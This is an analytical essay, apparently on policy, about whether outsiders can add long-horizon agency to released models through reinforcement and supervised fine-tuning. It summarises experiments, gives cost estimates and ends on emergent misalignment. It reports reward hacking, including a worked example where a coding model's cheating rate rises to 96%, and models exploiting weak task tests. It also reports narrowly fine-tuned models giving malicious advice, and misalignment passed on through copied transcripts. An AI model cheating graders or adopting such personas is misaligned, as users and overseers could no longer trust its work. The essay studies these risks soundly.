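If one mistake ruins a task of n steps, an agent that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, completes the task with probability pⁿ. Raising its reliability at each step from 95% to 99% therefore raises its success rate on a 20-step task from 36% to 82%, even though it has learned nothing new to do. The length of task it completes half the time, ln 0.5 / ln p, grows from about 14 steps to about 69. Better accuracy on single steps can thus turn an agent for short tasks into one for fairly long tasks, and a developer might get that accuracy by training on short tasks alone.

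An experiment at Scale, a company that sells training data, looks largely like this kind of gain. In *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter for Qwen2.5-14B on 3,000 tasks and tested it on MCP Atlas, Scale's own benchmark. Each task gives the agent a request and access to services such as databases, calendars and email, and a list of criteria determines the score. The share of criteria the agent covered rose from 23.5% to 30.4%, a relative gain of 29%. The share of tasks on which it met at least three-quarters of the criteria rose from 7.7% to 17.3%, a relative gain of 125%. How large the improvement looks therefore depends on where the benchmark sets its threshold.

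Training mostly made the agent more careful. Before training, it often reached its action limit without declaring the task finished. Afterwards, it usually stopped by itself, repeated fewer calls and more often got a call's parameters right the first time. The experiment is weak evidence about outcome reward, though, because the reward was the share of essential criteria met, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some of those criteria concerned intermediate steps. Dumitru and colleagues chose this reward because a pure outcome reward would have given no signal on the more than 85% of rollouts that did not fully solve their task.

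### Outcome reward alone on a small model

*Explore More, Drift Less* (September 2026) argues that this apparent need for partial credit comes from faults in how people run the training. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B in AppWorld, the simulated apps that Apple's LOOP project had also used, with no supervised fine-tuning beforehand. They used 90 tasks and ran 90 rounds of training, with 32 rollouts per task in each round. Rollouts could last up to 50 turns and averaged about 42. A rollout earned one point if the final state passed every hidden test and zero otherwise.

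The paper calls the first fault signal starvation. Since GRPO needs both successes and failures in a group, k attempts with a success rate of q teach the model something with probability

1 − qᵏ − (1 − q)ᵏ.

For a hard task with q = 5%, a group of 8 is informative 34% of the time and a group of 32 is informative 81% of the time. Small groups also distort the signal. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is +2.65 and each failure's is −0.38, so a single lucky rollout dominates the update. Apple's team had found that training on the hardest tasks was harmful and left them out, but with groups of 32, leaving them out lowered the score by 6 points.

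The other fault, which the paper calls policy drift, arises because a simulated workplace has a limited supply of tasks. The model meets the same ones repeatedly and can settle into a narrow set of habits. The remedy was a small penalty for moving away from the original model and a single update per batch of fresh rollouts. Without the penalty, the variety in the model's choices collapsed after about 70 rounds and its validation score stalled at 81.6%, compared with 87.3% when the penalty was used.

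Training raised the average score on AppWorld's standard test set from 22.8% to 79.5%. When allowed 100 turns at test time, the trained model scored 83.2% and the original 32.4%, so extra turns alone did not close the gap. In February 2026, the trained model ranked first on the public leaderboard. The researchers then applied the same principles to Qwen3.5-9B on software repair, excluding every repository in SWE-bench Verified from training. Its average score on that benchmark rose from 31.3% to 47.9%.

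Earlier papers found that a model trained by reinforcement learning solves no more in one attempt than the original solves in several, which would mean training only makes the model better at using abilities it already has. The new results contradict that finding.

| Test | Original model, best of four attempts | Trained model, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, standard test set | 58.9% | 86.9% |
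| AppWorld, harder test set that includes new apps | 37.7% | 67.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (Qwen3.5-9B) | 43.8% | 47.9% |

The researchers conclude that training extended what the model can do. However, four attempts are a weak test of what the original could already do, since a task it solves 5% of the time is solved in its best of four only about 19% of the time. In their training records, groups in which all 32 attempts failed had disappeared after about ten rounds, so the model was already finding at least one solution to nearly every training task, and outcome reward then strengthened those solutions. Fewer errors per step could account for much of the rest of the improvement. Over 42 independent steps, a rise in per-step reliability from 96.5% to 99.5% would lift the success rate from 22% to 81%, close to the observed change.

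A better test of the same question gives the original model more attempts. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained small models to solve competition maths problems with a code tool, and counted a problem as within reach if any of 32 attempts solved it. With suitable settings, the share of problems within reach rose by more than 10 points during training, along with the average score. It did not with more conservative settings, which kept the model close to its starting point. Tools probably matter because an agent that learns to run code can get results it could not have worked out by reasoning alone.

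The September paper has gaps, most of which its researchers acknowledge. Each variant was trained only once. Cutting the groups from 32 to 8 cut the score by 16.4 points, but it also cut the total number of rollouts to a quarter, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from uninformative groups. Similar runs stuck at about 47% before the team repaired faults in its AppWorld server, and comparable runs reached 73% to 74% afterwards, a larger difference than most of the algorithmic choices made. Both domains involve running code and checking results automatically, and the researchers make no claim about web browsing or open-ended research. For tasks that a program can check, the paper is still good evidence that an outsider needs neither a stronger agent to copy nor a hand-built scheme of partial rewards.

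### Gains outside the training environment

Surge AI, which builds training environments, tested how well training in its own product generalizes. The tasks imitate office work with spreadsheets, files, calendars and search, and usually take 25 to 40 tool-calling turns or more. The starting model, Qwen3.5-122B, fully passed only 16.8% of the training tasks in four attempts. Surge therefore began with supervised fine-tuning, then used reinforcement learning with partial credit, which gave a usable reward on 82.7% of the tasks.

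The trained model gained 17.3 points on held-out tasks from the training collection. It gained 9.6 on Toolathlon, a public benchmark that shares its name with the collection, 5.3 on τ²-Bench and 3.5 on BFCL-V4, which tests whether a model calls functions correctly. The gains on other benchmarks were between a fifth and a little over half as large. These proportions are rough because the benchmarks leave different amounts of room for improvement, and Surge has a commercial interest in showing transfer. But the model would not have improved on other benchmarks if it had only learned tricks specific to the training environment.

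Narrower training transfers less. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), an academic project on open training data, tested several agents built from Qwen3-32B on seven benchmarks, including DeepSWE, which was trained on software repairs. DeepSWE beat the original model by 13 points on SWE-bench Verified, but on Terminal-Bench 2.0 it scored 4.9% against the original's 7.5%. Its average gain over the six benchmarks other than SWE-bench Verified was only about 2 points. An outsider who trains a model this way seems to improve mainly its ability to repair code.

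### Whether the agent keeps going

Persistence is the part of agency that most worries supporters of limits, and a few experiments measured it. Surge found that reinforcement learning made its model better at finishing tasks. When a task required an output file, the original model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning often read the right documents and drafted some scripts but never wrote the file. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote the file and checked it. Surge says that nothing in the reward explicitly called for this. But the graders scored the final state of the workplace, so a missing file lowered the model's reward. That is enough to explain why it learned to write the file, without assuming a general drive.

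Raoof and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter model the same reinforcement learning on different sets of tasks, then observed its behavior on tasks outside the training set. After training on programming puzzles with solutions of about 20 lines, the agent made 41 tool calls per task instead of 31 and took 13 more turns. After training on freelance-style jobs graded by a language model, it took about 8 fewer turns than before and corrected itself 59% less often. Both versions outscored the starting model on the tests used to compare them. Whether outcome reward makes an agent more persistent thus depends on whether persistence increases reward in the training tasks.

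Training on the puzzles produced the best gains on software and command-line work and led to longer working sessions, even though none of the puzzles required the agent to find its way around a large project. A limit on task length, such as a rule against outcome reward for a day's work, would still allow this training. The extra persistence was unstable, however. Late in the run, the agent reasoned at ever greater length, about 80% of its attempts timed out, and its average reward fell from 0.51 to 0.13, so the team kept a version from before the collapse.

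Outcome training sometimes makes a model act less. Yu and colleagues took Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which its developer had trained to reason at length before answering, and gave it the same training on hard problems with a code tool. The model scored well from the start but rarely used the tool, and its calls fell to almost none even though the reward included a small bonus for each one. Reasoning alone already earned most of the reward, so the training reinforced reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of tool use corrected this, but the model then only matched an ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same kind.

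These measurements fit poorly with the idea that outcome reward alone trains a model to pursue goals in general. But they leave that idea mostly untested, because the agent never faced an access restriction or a user who wanted it to stop. Persistence within a task is also different from changes in honesty or values, which need separate tests.

### Copying agents

Raoof and colleagues used no reinforcement learning to train their own agent. They collected 100,000 transcripts of another agent at work and used supervised fine-tuning to make Qwen3-32B imitate them. The resulting agent averaged 44.8% across the seven benchmarks, against 22.8% for the original model, 26.7% for DeepSWE and 26.9% for another agent trained by reinforcement learning. This shows that imitation can be enough for a large gain. It doesn't prove that imitation works better than outcome reward, because the two agents trained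 by reinforcement learning had each trained on only about 4,500 examples.

The gain also extended to work unlike the training tasks, which came from software faults, questions by computer users and questions about a cryptocurrency system. On two tests that the team had kept out of its development work, the model's score rose from 6.8% to 47.8% for work with medical records and from 9.3% to 44.0% for financial research. The original model's very low scores suggest that part of the improvement came from learning how to operate in the testing software at all, as happened with the Nebius agent.

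The team ran more than 100 smaller experiments to find out which transcripts are worth copying. With the same total amount of text, a model trained only on transcripts of at least five turns scored 3.5 points higher than one trained on a random selection. OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.3-Codex scored higher than the open GLM-4.7, but training on GPT-5.3-Codex's transcripts gave worse results, so the team used GLM-4.7 for its final data.

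A limit on rewards alone would not cover copying a capable agent, which even an outsider with no money for reinforcement learning can do. It is too late to prevent this by leaving no capable agent to copy, because Raoof and colleagues have published their transcripts. Cohen's proposed exemption for models that only imitate people would not cover a model like this one, because it imitates a machine that learned to act.

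Copying and outcome reward also work well in sequence. Reinforcement learning alone failed on Qwen3-8B because the model did too poorly in the software to learn from its attempts. After a modest amount of copying, the same training added about 5 points on the main benchmarks. Three nearly identical runs differed by only about 2 points, so the gain is probably not due to chance. Together, the two stages raised the model's score 18 points above the original's. A model that had done more copying gained less from the reinforcement learning that followed.

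### What the starting models had already learned

Like the commercial projects, most of these experiments began with models that had already been through their developers' later training. Developers, including Alibaba, commonly use reinforcement learning in that stage, and *Explore More, Drift Less* does not document how much Qwen3-14B had received. Before the added training, Qwen3-14B completed 22.8% of AppWorld's tasks and Qwen3.5-9B solved almost a third of SWE-bench Verified. Raoof and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate what pretraining contributed because they began every supervised run from the Qwen3 family.

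How much agency a limit on training objectives would withhold depends on whether the model's existing abilities came from predicting text or from the developer's own reinforcement learning. The scores would be the same in both cases.

A few projects have started from base models. ToRL did so only for maths questions, and INTELLECT-3 first copied reasoning from DeepSeek's R1. *CM2* (2026) reports reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter base model, using 8,000 examples and a checklist of yes-or-no criteria for each turn as the reward. A language model simulated the tools, so real ones did not have to be built. The trained model beat a version trained by supervised fine-tuning by 8 points on τ²-Bench, 10 on BFCL-V4 and 12 on ToolSandbox. Because the reward was based on each turn, the experiment gives little evidence about rewarding the outcome of a long task.

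Even a base model may have been trained on examples of agent work. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from November, describes pretraining data that includes transcripts from its developers' own reinforcement learning runs and ordinary multistep text rewritten as sequences of tool calls. The developers compared base models pretrained with and without such data, giving both the same short introduction to agent work before reinforcement learning. The model pretrained on agent data trained more stably and reached a higher level.

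That comparison is the most relevant of these to the question. It suggests that an outsider would have a harder time adding agency to a model whose developer had kept agent transcripts out of pretraining. It also means that a limit only on training with rewards could leave much of an agent's behaviour in the base model, since a developer could include the outputs of models trained on outcomes in its next model's pretraining text.

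### An experiment that would settle the matter

A developer or a well-funded academic group could measure how much agency the added training gives by pretraining one model and then training two copies of it differently. The pretraining text would have to exclude agent transcripts and the output of reasoning models, which is simplest if it includes only text written before such systems existed. One copy would then get the full range of later training, including outcome reward on long tasks. The other would get only the training a limit allows, such as supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples and feedback on single answers.

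The researchers would next act as the outsider and give both copies reinforcement fine-tuning with the same tasks and graders, at perhaps one, ten and a hundred times a modest starting budget. The main comparison would be between the limited copy after this training and the unrestricted copy before it. If the limited copy caught up at the lowest budget, the limit would have withheld almost nothing from outsiders. If it needed a hundred times as much, the limit would have kept most outsiders from obtaining the agent for a while. If it never caught up, the developer's training must have supplied something that the outsider's could not.

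Researchers could train another copy of the limited model on the published agent transcripts before any reinforcement learning. Comparing its agency with that of the other copies would measure how much the model gains from imitation alone.

Each of these comparisons would need more than scores on the training tasks. The researchers would have to run the four checks on every version: success at several task lengths, the untrained model's best of about a hundred attempts, benchmarks built by other teams, and persistence in unrelated work where the right response is to stop. They would also need to repeat the runs, because differences of a point or two can arise by chance.

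How much agency the added training gives might depend on the model's size. A model small enough for an academic group to pretrain may lack abilities that a frontier model picks up from text. If so, an outsider's failure to make it an agent through fine-tuning would be weak evidence about a model with a trillion parameters. Only a large developer could run the experiment at frontier scale, where the result matters most, and it would have to build, at least internally, the agent that the restriction was meant to prevent.

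## What long-horizon training costs a third party

An outsider who retrains a released model pays for computing, tasks with graders, and staff who can keep the training running. The argument that limits on training objectives fail without release controls holds only if at least some outsiders can afford the total. Published runs from 2025 and 2026 give good figures for computing, rough ones for tasks, and almost none for staff.

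### Computing

The chips spend most of their time generating rollouts and the rest turning scores into new weights. A rough estimate of the chip-hours H is

H = (N × k × e × L) / (3,600 × v) + U

where N is the number of tasks, k the attempts at each task per pass, e the number of passes through the tasks, L the tokens per attempt, v the tokens that one chip processes per second, and U the chip-hours that the training updates take. Multiplying H by the hourly rent gives the bill.

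DeepSWE, a software agent built on Qwen3-32B, is a useful example because Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) gives most of these quantities. There were 4,500 tasks, and each of the 200 training steps used 64 of them with eight attempts per task, so e is about 2.8 and the number of attempts is 102,400. The run took six days on 64 H100 chips, so H is 9,216 chip-hours, or a little over five minutes of one chip's time per attempt.

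Together AI gives the total but not the split between rollouts and updates. A later project, described below, used three-quarters of its machines for rollouts. At that ratio, DeepSWE would have spent about 6,900 chip-hours on rollouts and 2,300 on updates. If every attempt had filled the 64,000-token context that the team allowed when testing the finished model, the run would have processed 6.6 billion tokens, or about 260 per second on each rollout chip. Real attempts were probably shorter, which would make the speed proportionally lower.

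*Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026) uses a rental price of $2.00 an hour for an H20, the slower H100 variant that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. At that rate, DeepSWE's final run would cost about $18,400. Doubling the rate to allow for the faster H100 gives $36,900.

The cost of a final training run doesn't include the failed attempts before it. The DeepSWE team also tried starting from four versions of the model that had been trained to imitate Claude's transcripts, and none improved in 100 training steps. Training on two other task collections brought little improvement. Each step of the final run also needed 512 sandboxes at once, on a separate cluster that could grow past 1,000 processor cores.

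DeepSWE's tasks are repairs to existing code that amount to much less than a day's work. In the formula, cost rises in proportion to L, and the updates also grow with L. If each attempt ran to a million tokens, the same number of attempts would cost about $290,000 at $2 an hour. A weak starting model would also need more attempts, because it would rarely succeed.

A larger model lowers v. At the prices Thinking Machines Lab listed in autumn 2026, generating 6.6 billion tokens with the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi-K3.1-Pro and training on them would cost about $370,000, before any charge for re-reading the context on every turn. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* reports much smaller reinforcement learning runs, which cost $76 on a web-browsing test and $108 on a simulated household, not counting discarded trial runs.

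The computers that host the sandboxes can cost as much as the chips. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on command-line tasks, scoring only the outcome. Each of 500 steps used eight tasks with 32 attempts per task, so 128,000 attempts contributed to the training. The model had to make many more, because it failed every attempt at roughly 40% of the tasks, and the software replaced groups of attempts that carried no signal. The run took one to two days on eight H100 machines, six of which generated rollouts. With the usual eight chips per machine, the chips would cost $3,100 to $6,100 at $2 per chip-hour. Ivison and colleagues estimate that hosted sandboxes would have added about $3,150, so they built their own system. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 20.5% to 29.6%.

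### Tasks and environments

For software work, an outsider can get tasks almost free. DeepSWE's tasks came from a public collection. Ivison and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write 13,565 tasks, each with its own files, instructions and tests, and published them. When they had GPT-5.6 Sol inspect the initial tasks, it classified 76.4% as having tests too weak to enforce the correct solution and 10.9% as giving away the answer in the starting files. GPT-5.6 Sol then rewrote the faulty tasks. An outsider who skipped this repair would have spent the computing budget rewarding the model being trained for exploiting bad tests.

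Training on office work costs more because someone has to imitate the workplace and write a fair grader. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI's newsletter, collected prices from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers.

| Purchase | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000; occasionally $20,000 for complex software work |
| Replica of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality replica of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
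| Contract with a supplier | $300,000 to $500,000 in cases one researcher had seen; often seven figures per quarter, according to a founder |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

The website figure comes from SemiAnalysis, which also reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of such replicas to develop ChatGPT Agent. A buyer pays once and can reuse a replica with later models. An outsider who doesn't mind competitors training on the same tasks can also avoid paying for exclusive access. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* advertises more than 50,000 ready-made tasks in over 30 domains for licence.

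Mercor claims that a buyer needs surprisingly few training tasks. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) describes how Applied Compute trained the open model GLM-4.6 on 874 of Mercor's tasks, set in 50 simulated workplaces. Training made one pass over the tasks, with no supervised fine-tuning beforehand. On the 480 tasks of APEX-Agents, both the average score and the share of tasks completed in one attempt nearly doubled. Epoch AI reports that the APEX-Agents tasks would take a professional 1.8 hours on average, so the training counts as long-horizon.

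GLM-4.6 completed 3.8% of the tasks before training, so even after its score doubled, it still failed more than 92% of them. At the prices Barber and Denain collected, 874 tasks would cost between $175,000 and $1.75 million, for a gain of less than four percentage points. Foody and colleagues point out that scores rose almost in a straight line during training, and they expect more tasks to keep helping. That seems plausible, although Mercor sells the tasks and so has a financial interest in that conclusion.

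For an outsider, expert tasks can cost far more than the computing used to train on them. DeepSWE's computing cost about $4 per task, so even a $200 task would have cost 50 times as much as training on it. For leading developers, computing costs more than the tasks. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that they should pay for better tasks because they spend so much on computing for each one. Barber and Denain cite the company's estimate of about $2,400 in computing per task, nearly 600 times DeepSWE's figure. Mechanize sells environments, and its estimate is high because it values computing at the price developers charge customers. Even a tenth of that estimate would be far more than the DeepSWE team spent per task.

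In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the number of environments, tasks and attempts separately to measure which kind of data helps most. They defined loss as the negative logarithm of the success rate. For Qwen3-8B on maths and code, doubling the variety of environments removed about 25% of the loss that more data could remove, doubling the tasks about 16%, and doubling the attempts per task about 7%. Two runs that used the same amount of computation but divided it differently ended 14 percentage points apart. The best division was up to 1.7 times as efficient as the common practice of sampling more attempts.

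This order of priorities favours whoever can afford many environments, but AI-written ones may be good enough. He and colleagues found that training could use about nine synthetic environments for every real one before it collapsed, but only about three synthetic tasks for every real task. Their models had at most 14 billion parameters, and their result seems hard to reconcile with the AppWorld experiment on Qwen3-14B, where 32 attempts per task worked much better than eight. Task difficulty may explain the difference, since extra attempts matter most on tasks the model rarely solves.

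### What OpenAI charged

OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service, now closing, did the computing for outside users, but it was expensive. Training o4-mini cost $100 an hour. In *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?*, Jesson found that reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini cost 100 to 700 times more than supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 mini on the same amount of data. Jesson wrote the comparison for TensorZero, whose software runs both kinds of fine-tuning.

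| Task | Reinforcement fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning on the same data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting names from text | $65.07 for 10 examples | $0.09 | Reinforcement helped, but supervised fine-tuning on all the examples, for $0.41, did better |
| Command-line work | $168.57 for 2 conversations | $0.70 | Reinforcement improved the model; supervised fine-tuning made its model worse |
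| Customer service | Within the same range of cost ratios | Far cheaper | Reinforcement made the model worse; supervised fine-tuning did better |

The command-line result is the most interesting for agents, because supervised fine-tuning failed even with all the available conversations. However, the comparison used two different starting models and very little data. The two command-line conversations supplied 17 separate responses to train on, because the general service could not call tools during training. Jesson's experiment therefore shows what OpenAI's service cost but provides little evidence about outcome reward over a long rollout. The cost ratio also depends on OpenAI's prices, and an outsider renting chips would see a different one.

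### Cheaper methods

Supervised fine-tuning on another agent's transcripts avoids most of the rollouts that reinforcement learning needs, and it can work better. The agent that Raoof and colleagues trained this way scored 54.0% on SWE-bench Verified, while DeepSWE, trained with reinforcement learning from the same starting model, scored 42.2%.

*PivotRL* (2026), from researchers at NVIDIA and Berkeley, combines imitation with reinforcement learning. It splits a capable agent's transcripts into single turns. At each turn, the model proposes several next actions, and a grader accepts any that would serve as well as the recorded one. PivotRL keeps only difficult turns with mixed results, because on about 71% of randomly chosen turns the proposed actions either all passed or all failed, and those turns would have taught the model nothing. It then trains the model on one-turn rollouts from the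 remaining turns.

On SWE-bench, PivotRL reached the same accuracy as reinforcement learning on whole tasks with about a quarter of the turns and about 5.5 times less rollout time. Supervised fine-tuning on the same transcripts scored higher than PivotRL on SWE-bench, 37.4% against 32.7%, but lower on the three other agent benchmarks. It also lowered the model's unrelated skills by nearly ten points on average, while PivotRL left them almost unchanged.

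Like other forms of copying, PivotRL needs a capable agent to supply the transcripts. It trains an agent for long tasks with rewards that each apply to a single turn, so a ban on outcome reward for long tasks would allow it.

Evolution strategies save memory instead of rollouts. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ESOpt*, make G copies of the model, add different random noise to the weights of each, and let every copy attempt the task. They then move the original weights towards the noise that scored well:

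θ ← θ + (α / G) · Σᵢ R̂ᵢ εᵢ

Here εᵢ is the noise in copy i, R̂ᵢ is how far its score lies above or below the group's average, and α sets the size of the step. The chips need only enough memory to run the model, because this method skips tracing the reward back through the model's calculations, the step that takes up so much memory in ordinary training. For a 4-billion-parameter model, it needed 8.41 gigabytes, compared with 58.88 for GRPO.

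Zheng and colleagues also argue that evolution strategies suit long tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning multiplies one final reward by a sum over all H actions, so the noise in its estimate grows roughly in proportion to H if each action has only a weak effect on the result. Evolution strategies multiply the reward by one random change to the model, regardless of the number of actions. In a test on Sudoku puzzles, evolution strategies used about as much computation as GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, but took about half the time on the longest puzzles, 9.4 hours against 19.0 on four H100s, or about $75 of chip time against $152. GRPO scored higher on puzzles with ten missing cells (67.7% to 62.5%), and evolution strategies scored higher on those with 15 (53.1% to 40.6%).

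The Sudoku test used only 32 puzzles of each length, and a 15-move puzzle is a much smaller task than a day of programming. The more useful result for an outsider is that the same method trained every weight of a 27-billion-parameter model on four H100s, which Zheng and colleagues consider impractical with ordinary reinforcement learning. The model's success rate on 165 web tasks rose from 29.5% to 36.2%. At $2 an hour each, four H100s cost $192 a day.

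### Skilled staff and AI agents

Expertise is the hardest cost to put in dollars. Mercor's guide to training a 397-billion-parameter model with SkyRL credits seven people by name, along with others, and much of it covers work done before training. The staff had to keep hundreds of simultaneous rollouts from hanging, crashing or exceeding the AI judge's rate limits. They had to record the exact tokens the model produced, because converting its text back into tokens can give a different sequence, and training would then adjust the model for tokens it never produced. They also checked that the model could learn a set of 32 tasks before paying for the full run. The model struggled to learn tasks graded on changed files until the team replaced the tool that compared the files.

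AI agents already do part of this work. Mercor recommends having them read rollouts to find faulty tools, and using Anthropic's Claude Code for one overnight session to speed up the training software. In the Tmax project, AI models wrote and repaired the tasks, which others pay experts to do. Public recipes such as Mercor's also reduce the expertise required, because the next team doesn't have to rediscover most of these problems.

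An experiment from November 2026 went further and left the whole training cycle to an AI agent. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) gave GPT 6.1 Sol a server with one GPU and a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B whose tendency to refuse harmful requests had been removed. The agent had to make the model safe again without making it useless. For 12 hours, it repeatedly wrote example conversations, trained a fresh adapter on them and measured the result on 338 questions.

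On 337 questions held back for a final test, graders counted harmful help in 470 of 663 judgements before the repair and in one afterwards. They counted it in 26 for Google's official release. The repaired model wrongly refused harmless requests in 25 of 348 judgements, which broke a limit the researchers had set. The agent did competent work for a small sum, but the researchers supplied the questions, the score and the rules for accepting a result.

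This is still some distance from long-horizon reinforcement learning. The agent used supervised fine-tuning on short conversations, with no simulated workplace or long rollouts, and Skye and Eam leave reinforcement learning to future work. The agent's main advantage was quick feedback. The version it chose was numbered 53, so if it numbered its attempts in order, a cycle took about 14 minutes on average. Repeating DeepSWE's six-day run 53 times would take 318 days and cost about $980,000 at $2 per chip-hour. An agent learning by trial and error at that scale needs either a large budget or the judgement to get by with far fewer trials, and neither this experiment nor Mercor's guide provides evidence of that judgement. The results do suggest that an outsider with some experience could now run a standard recipe with fewer colleagues.

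### Three budgets

The table compares three projects. Computing costs use a rate of $2 per chip-hour. Mercor wrote its own tasks, so their costs use the market prices above.

| | Academic group (Tmax) | Start-up (Mercor and SkyRL) | Leading developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $3,100–6,100 per run; about $40,000–80,000 to compare 13 task collections | About $54,000 for each week on 20 machines of eight chips | About $19 billion projected for OpenAI's research and development in 2026 |
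| Tasks | Written and repaired by AI models | $390,000–3.9 million for 1,928 expert tasks | More than $1 billion a year, discussed at Anthropic |
| Result | 9-billion-parameter model: 20.5% → 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 397-billion-parameter model: 16.1% → 27.3% on APEX-Agents | 73.5% (Opus 5.5) and 82.4% (Gemini 4 Argon) on APEX-Agents |

The last column covers a developer's whole programme, so it overstates the cost of one agent. The scores for leading models come from Mercor's public ranking and may not match the start-up's test exactly, because Mercor has been revising the benchmark. The difference is still large.

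Since early 2025, third parties have needed less and less compute to reach a given level of capability. In July 2025, DeepSWE was among the best open coding agents, and its final training run took 9,216 chip-hours. Eleven months later, the Tmax team trained a useful command-line agent with at most a third as many chip-hours, using a model about a quarter of the size and more attempts. Anyone can download the Tmax tasks and code.

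Leading developers have increased their spending faster than most outsiders could match. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's 2026 research and development computing at roughly double the 2025 figure. Tasks have also grown longer. Mechanize reports transcripts of about 100,000 tokens in the newest training tasks, compared with 20,000 in SWE-bench Verified, and cites an Epoch AI estimate that lengths grow fivefold each year. Training on the latest kind of task is therefore becoming more expensive for outsiders. A well-funded company can still afford it. Cursor, for example, estimates that it did most of the computation behind Composer 2.5 itself.

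For a third party, the choice of starting model matters more than the training budget. Mercor started its first project in January with an open model that completed 3.8% of APEX-Agents, and its September project with one that completed 16.1%. That difference of about 12 points, before Mercor did any training, is three times what the 874 expert tasks had added in the first project. Better surrounding software may account for some of it. Mercor got the rest for free because Alibaba had paid for it. A training-objective limit that Alibaba accepted would remove part of that head start.

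## Whether small-scale reinforcement fine-tuning changes a model's dispositions

An outsider who retrains a released model may change its dispositions as well as its skill at the chosen task. A disposition is a model's tendency to act a certain way across many situations, including ones it never met in training. Examples are lying when it would help and tampering with the software that supervises it. Much of the risk that limits on training objectives are meant to avoid comes from dispositions. Outsiders' training runs are usually small compared with a leading developer's, often between a few thousand and a hundred thousand rollouts.

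### Why narrow training can have broad effects

Many different changes to the weights can raise a model's reward. If a grader rewards bad medical advice, the model could learn a separate wrong answer to each question, or it could become more like a careless or malicious adviser in general, which would produce wrong answers to all the questions. The general change may be easier for training to find, and it would also affect questions unrelated to medicine. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) explains that such a change is possible because models pick up patterns of behaviour from the text they learn to predict, so they can act like different types of people, or "personas".

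Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, derive how far training should shift a trait. Let r be a kind of answer the model might give to a prompt, p(r) its probability before training, g(r) the chance that it earns the reward, and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best model under that penalty gives the answer the probability

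p*(r) = p(r) · w(r) / Z, with w(r) = exp(g(r)/β),

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If s(r) is the chance that the answer is safe, the average safety of the model's answers changes by

Cov(s, w) / E[w],

with the covariance and the average taken over the starting model's answers. Safety therefore shifts only if safe answers earn systematically more or less reward than unsafe ones.

In an invented example, a coding model cheats on 2% of its attempts. Its cheats always pass the grader, and its honest attempts pass 30% of the time. Training with a weak penalty (β = 0.1) raises the cheating rate to about 96%. With a penalty ten times as strong, the rate rises to only 4%. If the grader catches every cheat, training with the weak penalty reduces the rate to about 0.1%.

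The formula's main weakness is that it treats each prompt separately, which implies that a model keeps its old answers to any prompt with no reward attached. But a model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update made for one can alter its answers to others. Experiments have found that rewarding bad advice about cars can change what a model says about political power.

### Emergent misalignment in supervised fine-tuning

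Betley and colleagues discovered this spread in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming (recounted in the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025).

Wang and colleagues got the same effect by training models on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on correct answers in the same fields did not cause it. A GPT-4o model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user wanted ideas for making money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. The researchers tested the models with 44 unrelated prompts and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an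 intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

To find out why, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment. Amplifying the most influential one, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that in several other studies misalignment was also tied to a small, controllable part of the model's internal activity. It often appeared abruptly, so an outsider who tested a model only early in training could miss it.

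Deliberately bad synthetic data causes misalignment more easily than ordinary mistakes do. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on real human errors, including vulnerable code and wrong maths solutions, misalignment stayed below 1% in every version that still answered coherently. Misalignment is also easy to reverse. In a model trained on insecure code, further training on 200 harmless examples suppressed it completely.

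Outsiders who begin by training a model on another agent's transcripts may also pass on that agent's misalignment. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning on synthetic transcripts from a model instructed to act adversarially passed on misalignment even after the harmful actions were removed. When the model writing the transcripts had no such instructions, the result depended on which model it was. A company that buys or downloads transcripts usually cannot check how the model that wrote them was prompted.

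### Rewards for bad answers and for cheating

A reward contains far less information than a written example, so it was not obvious that reinforcement learning would cause the same spread. Wang and colleagues tested this on o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and on a version of it without safety training. They wrote one grader that rewarded inaccurate answers and another that rewarded accurate ones, and applied them to insecure code and to health, legal and car advice.

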